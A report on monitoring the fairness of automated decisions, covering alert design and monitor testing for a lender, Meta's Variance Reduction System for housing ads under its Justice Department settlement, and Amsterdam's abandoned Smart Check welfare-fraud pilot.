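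The lender can also combine related alerts. One broken feed might push three fairness figures past their limits for each of five products, and the team should receive one message instead of 15. If the team mutes an alert while it repairs a known fault, the mute should expire automatically. Otherwise, the alert will still be muted when a different fault occurs.

### Categories, baselines and tests of the monitor

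Changing the application form's question about group membership can immediately change the gap, even if every decision stays the same. Suppose the lender adds a "mixed" category, and 80 of group B's usual 400 applicants choose it. The lender approves 44 of those 80 (55%), which leaves group B with 124 approvals from 320 applicants. Group B's approval rate drops from 42% to about 39%, and the gap with group A grows from 8 points to about 11. The lender could ask both versions of the question for a few months and calculate the gap each way to see how much of any later change comes from the new form.

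Baselines also go out of date. A baseline from a year when a lender offered only secured loans would be a poor guide once the lender added unsecured ones. The 2026 review recommends checking whether old data still suit the current model and conditions before using them to set a threshold, then testing the threshold on data from a later period. It also recommends examining a sample of cases that triggered no alert, because reviewing only the alerts would not reveal problems the monitor missed.

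A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, since a broken one sends no alerts. The lender can test it by putting deliberate faults into a copy of the log. For example, an engineer could change 24 of group B's approvals to refusals, which would lower the group's approval rate to 36% and raise the gap to 14 points. If the lender uses CUSUM with an alert level of 5 points, two such weeks in a row should trigger an alert. Deleting all the group labels should produce a warning that the gap is missing, not a gap of zero. The test should continue until the right person has opened the message.

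A short weekly message, such as "2,000 decisions checked, no alerts", would also help. If it doesn't arrive, or shows only 1,200 decisions, someone will know to check the monitoring. According to Naveed and colleagues, the field's unsolved problems include how to test monitors systematically and how to retire old ones without leaving gaps.

### Fear of creating evidence

Some organisations may avoid monitoring because its results could help someone sue them. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) reports that practitioners feared legal liability if they used demographic data to uncover discrimination without a clear plan to fix it. It also cites testimony to the US Congress that financial institutions were not confident they could avoid liability for disparities they discovered. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) makes the same point but relies on earlier research.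 *Awareness in Practice* (2019) found that technology companies were unsure what group data they could properly collect.

This is good evidence that the fear exists, but it doesn't show how many organisations have stopped measuring because of it. They could also have stopped because of cost, lack of data or lack of interest. The fear has some basis, since a lender that records a large gap every week for two years and does nothing has created strong evidence against itself.

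US credit law offers lenders only limited protection. Regulation B keeps the results of some self-tests confidential if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, but this covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending testers to branches. It does not cover statistical analysis of the lender's existing loan files, which is what a fairness dashboard provides. A lender is better protected if it decides before launch how it will respond to an alert, and then records what it did.

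### Costs, suppliers and evidence of effectiveness

For a lender with 2,000 decisions a week, the calculations cost little, and most of the expense is staff time. Computing costs can still build up unnoticed. AWS warns customers that scheduled monitoring jobs repeatedly start up machines, and that the charges continue until someone deletes the schedule.

Suppliers can also withdraw their products. AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Clarify availability change*, closed Clarify on the same day. Existing customers can keep using both, but AWS plans no new features. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists about 20 services that AWS moved into maintenance together, so these closures are weak evidence of declining interest in fairness.

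Customers who adopt the suggested replacement have to set their own fairness thresholds. AWS supplies default thresholds for other metrics, such as an alert when accuracy falls below 0.80, but none for fairness gaps.

In its instructions, AWS suggests sending an alert whenever a gap crosses the customer's threshold and doesn't mention a confidence interval. If this lender had been using Clarify's interval rule with a limit of 10 points and followed those instructions literally, its false alarms would rise from about one every five years to about 12 a year. The lender should run the old and new systems side by side for a few months before switching, and keep its own weekly counts so that changing supplier doesn't erase its history.

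There is little evidence that any of these products work as intended. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Of those, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the 45 are product websites. Eight of the 24 methods in the academic literature were evaluated in live use, compared with one of the 54 in other sources. The review left out methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used, unless there was evidence of real deployment, so it does not cover everything researchers have proposed.

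Most of the evaluations measured technical performance, such as how accurately a tool detects faults or how fast it runs. Few measured the effects on staff or business results. The nine live evaluations cover machine-learning monitoring in general, so they offer little evidence on whether fairness alerts lead to fairer decisions.

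## What monitoring found in Meta's housing ads and Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Meta and the city of Amsterdam both measured fairness on live decisions, and outsiders have examined the results. Meta's monitoring began with a June 2022 lawsuit in which the US Justice Department alleged that the way Meta targets and delivers housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty at the time according to the department's case summary, and agreed to build a system that measures and corrects who sees each housing ad.

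### How Meta compares two audiences

A landlord can advertise a flat to everyone within 15 miles of a city centre, the smallest radius Meta allows for housing ads, but most of those people will not see the ad. Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, its software runs an auction and scores each ad partly on how likely that person is to respond. The ad may therefore go mostly to one group even though the landlord excluded no one in that area.

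The Variance Reduction System (VRS) compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The comparison uses impressions, each of which is one display of an ad to one person:

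eligible share = the group's impressions of all ads ÷ the eligible audience's impressions of all ads

delivered share = the group's impressions of this ad ÷ everyone's impressions of this ad

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |delivered share − eligible share|

"Variance" here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two audiences to match, not the usual statistical measure. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience and 62% of the ad's impressions go to men, the variance is 12%.

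The measure is lenient towards small groups, as this invented ad shows.

| Estimated group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| African American | 14% | 4% | 10 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The variance is (10 + 0 + 10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits. But African American users received 0.29 times the impressions their eligible share implies, while White users received 1.18 times theirs. The ratio of these figures is about 0.24, so the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 0.8, would flag this ad.

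The baseline weights people by how many ads they saw last month, so someone who saw 300 counts ten times as much as someone who saw 30. It therefore reflects who uses Facebook heavily, not who is looking for a home. Five impressions for one woman count the same as one each for five women. The system also doesn't test whether the advertiser's criteria are fair. Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by age, sex or postcode, but if most people within the landlord's 15-mile radius are White, a perfect score means showing the ad mostly to White people.

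### Estimated ethnicity and deliberate noise

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their ethnicity from surname and postcode area with BISG, the method described earlier. It assigns a user to a group when the estimated probability for that group passes 50%. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews Meta's results, tested this cut-off on invented users and ads in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Raising the cut-off to 60% lowered the share of ads with a variance of at most 5% from 53.5% to 52.2%, and raised the share with at most 10% from about 78% to 80.5%. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice. The test measured how much the results depend on the cut-off, but not how much they differ from results based on users' real ethnicity.

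To protect privacy, Meta adds random noise to each group's impression count. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Meta's engineers, gives a formula for the noise. When one impression can change a count by at most 1, the standard deviation is

√(2 × ln(1.25 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε

where a smaller ε means more privacy and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 impressions.

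Because impressions arrive continuously, Meta adds fresh noise to each batch and sums the batches. If each batch holds 40 impressions and its noise has a standard deviation of 10, an ad with 1,000 impressions has 25 batches, and the noise in a group's total has a standard deviation of 10 × √25 = 50, or 5% of the ad's impressions. For an ad with 4,000 impressions, the standard deviation is 100, or 2.5%. Small ads are therefore harder to measure, and the settlement's targets exclude ads with fewer than 300 impressions.

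Guidehouse had Meta process the same invented data 30 times to test the effect of the noise. The noise made the figures for single ads unreliable but hardly changed the overall share across thousands of ads. One ad's variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so chance alone could make it meet the stricter limit or fail the looser one. The share of all ads within 5% ranged only from 53.9% to 54.3%.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

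According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the VRS does not adjust an ad during its first batch of impressions, after which it measures the variance. A controller then decides for each potential viewer whether to raise the ad's score in the auction, and the system measures the variance again after each batch.

Suppose women have received too few impressions of the landlord's ad. The ad's bid for the next user is worth 2.00 and its quality score is 0.50, so its total of 2.50 loses to a rival's 3.20. If the controller multiplies the bid by 1.5, the total becomes 3.50 and the user sees the ad. The engineers' design fixes the multiplier at a size that would lift an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. Separate controllers handle sex and ethnicity, and if their outputs differ, the system makes no adjustment.

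The controller receives a summary of the user's past activity and a noisy indication of which groups the ad has under-served, but not the user's sex or ethnicity. It has learned in simulations which kinds of user tend to reduce the variance. Meta acknowledges that the activity summaries probably correlate to some extent with sex and ethnicity; the controller could not reduce the variance without such a correlation.

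The VRS also corrects variance in the same way whatever its cause. Meta notes that variance can come from rival advertisers, a spike in traffic or chance as easily as from demographic patterns. Automatic correction like this would be dangerous for a lender, because it could hide a broken data feed or steering by staff. It is easier to defend for ads, where each decision is small and a wrong adjustment means that someone misses one view of an ad.

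The best evidence that the adjustments work is a two-week randomised test on Meta's live system. Raising scores alone cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for ethnicity. A version that could also lower scores cut it by 76% and 54%. These reductions are relative, so if 40% of ads had been over the limit for ethnicity, the better version would have left about 18% over it. Both versions did worse than in simulation, where the better one had reduced the share by 92% and 68%.

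### The targets and the results

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets it had negotiated with Meta. They set the share of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10% and at most 5%, and they rose in April, August and December 2023. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the department describes as the vast majority. The first results are from Guidehouse's first report and the later ones from its fifth.

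| Characteristic and permitted variance | Target for April 2023 | First result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, and Meta met those too. Guidehouse confirmed compliance in all five of its reports, which run to August 2024.

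The rise between the two results is probably real, but the columns count different ads. In 2023 the figures covered only ads that started and finished within the same four months. From 2024 they covered every ad that finished in the period, whenever it had started. The new rule may have contributed to the rise by including longer campaigns, which give the controller more time to correct an imbalance.

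Even in the last of these periods, about one larger ad in seven had a variance above 10% for ethnicity. The targets don't limit how unbalanced those ads can be, and they count every ad equally. If 81 ads with 1,500 impressions each had variances of 10% or less and 19 ads with a million impressions each did not, Meta would meet the 81% target even though more than 99% of the impressions came from ads that failed.

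### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The settlement required a reviewer that neither side had already used in the case and allowed the court to resolve disputes over access to information.

For each ad, Guidehouse received the number of impressions by sex and by estimated ethnicity, and recalculated the variance. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic. But Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it couldn't check the counts themselves. Meta also doesn't keep the full list of people eligible to see each ad. The list exists only briefly before Meta draws a daily sample of about 6,000 people per ad, so nobody can draw a different sample later.

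Guidehouse worked around this by inventing 10 million users and 10,000 ads and running them through Meta's software. Meta's samples had the same mix of sexes and ethnic groups as random ones, and its ethnicity counts differed from Guidehouse's own by about 0.02% at most. This is good evidence that the software does what Meta describes, but weaker evidence about the live figures, because they also depend on the data Meta feeds into it.

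The report handles incomplete data well by including a worst-case check. Some ads had noticeably different totals when Guidehouse counted impressions by sex and by ethnicity, mainly because Meta could not classify everyone. Guidehouse treated every ad with a discrepancy above 20% or too small a sample as a failure. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the share within 10% for ethnicity fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%. Any organisation with missing group data could run the same check.

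If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the likely cause and its remedy. The Justice Department could have started the formal dispute process on that ground only after two misses in a row, which would take eight months. That process allows at least 60 more days of talks before anyone goes to court. The delay gives Meta time to fix a technical fault, but people looking for a home in the meantime would not have benefited from the correction.

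The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the two sides extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or report on them. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it does not require anyone to publish a variance figure.

### Did home-seekers benefit?

The VRS made the audiences for housing ads more balanced, but that doesn't necessarily give anyone more access to housing. If an ad gets 620 impressions among men and 380 among women, from an audience split equally, moving 120 impressions from men to women would remove the variance and help women. Cutting the men's impressions to 380 would also remove the variance, but without helping anyone. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) criticises the settlement for allowing this second approach, known as "leveling down". In tests with real ads, the system reduced variance but raised what advertisers paid for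 each person they reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people.

A better target would also set a minimum for how many different people in each group see an ad. It would still not measure the outcome that matters, which is who enquires about a home and who gets one. Neither the current targets nor Guidehouse's reports cover this.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and the city hoped the model would make it more accurately and more fairly. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them from migrant backgrounds, of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

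Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a 2025 investigation. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, to estimate whether an application was worth investigating. The city deliberately left out nationality, sex and age. In tests before launch, the model still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones.

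The city's team responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to cases where the records showed a significant mistake by an applicant with a non-Western nationality, and more weight to similar cases among applicants with Western nationalities. After this change, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate in tests.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate. The city ended the project late that year.

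The model had learned from past investigations, which covered only people whom staff had chosen to investigate, so a correction that balanced those records would not necessarily balance a new set of applicants. This may explain the reversal, though chance may also have contributed, because gaps measured on few applicants are noisy.

Whatever the cause, a city relying on the pre-launch test would have fully deployed the model believing it was fair. An alert set only to detect harm to non-Dutch applicants would also have missed the new bias. A monitor should check for gaps in both directions, and for groups the correction was not meant to help.

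### How the two cases compare

| | Meta | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the standard | Meta and the Justice Department, with a court order | The city |
| Who held the data | Meta, which gave the reviewer totals for each ad | The city |
| What triggered action | Software adjusted ads automatically, and a missed target required an explanation | Officials judged the results of the pilot |
| Effect on the people concerned | More balanced audiences, with no evidence on housing | No wider use of a model that had not proved fairer or more accurate |

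Meta, unlike Amsterdam, had to answer to an outside party, but its targets were negotiable and it could meet them without showing that anyone was better off. Amsterdam had no binding numerical target, yet it took the stronger action by stopping its pilot. Stopping was easier for the city because caseworkers were already doing the job and the model had failed on accuracy as well as fairness. A biased model that saved a lot of money would have been harder to stop.

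The people affected had little control in either case. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, and went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections. The pilot put the people it was meant to protect at risk, because a wrong flag could expose an honest applicant to an intrusive investigation. Stopping it prevented further harm from the model but returned applicants to the judgement of caseworkers, who may also be biased.

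Two cases can't show how often monitoring leads to fairer decisions. Both organisations were under unusual scrutiny, and a company that measured a gap and ignored it would be unlikely to publish the evidence. Neither case tests the kind of alert the lender would use. Meta's software corrects ads without waiting for a person to investigate, and Amsterdam's officials were already watching a short trial. The lender's risk team would have to notice an alert during routine work, perhaps years after launch, when nobody outside the company is paying attention.
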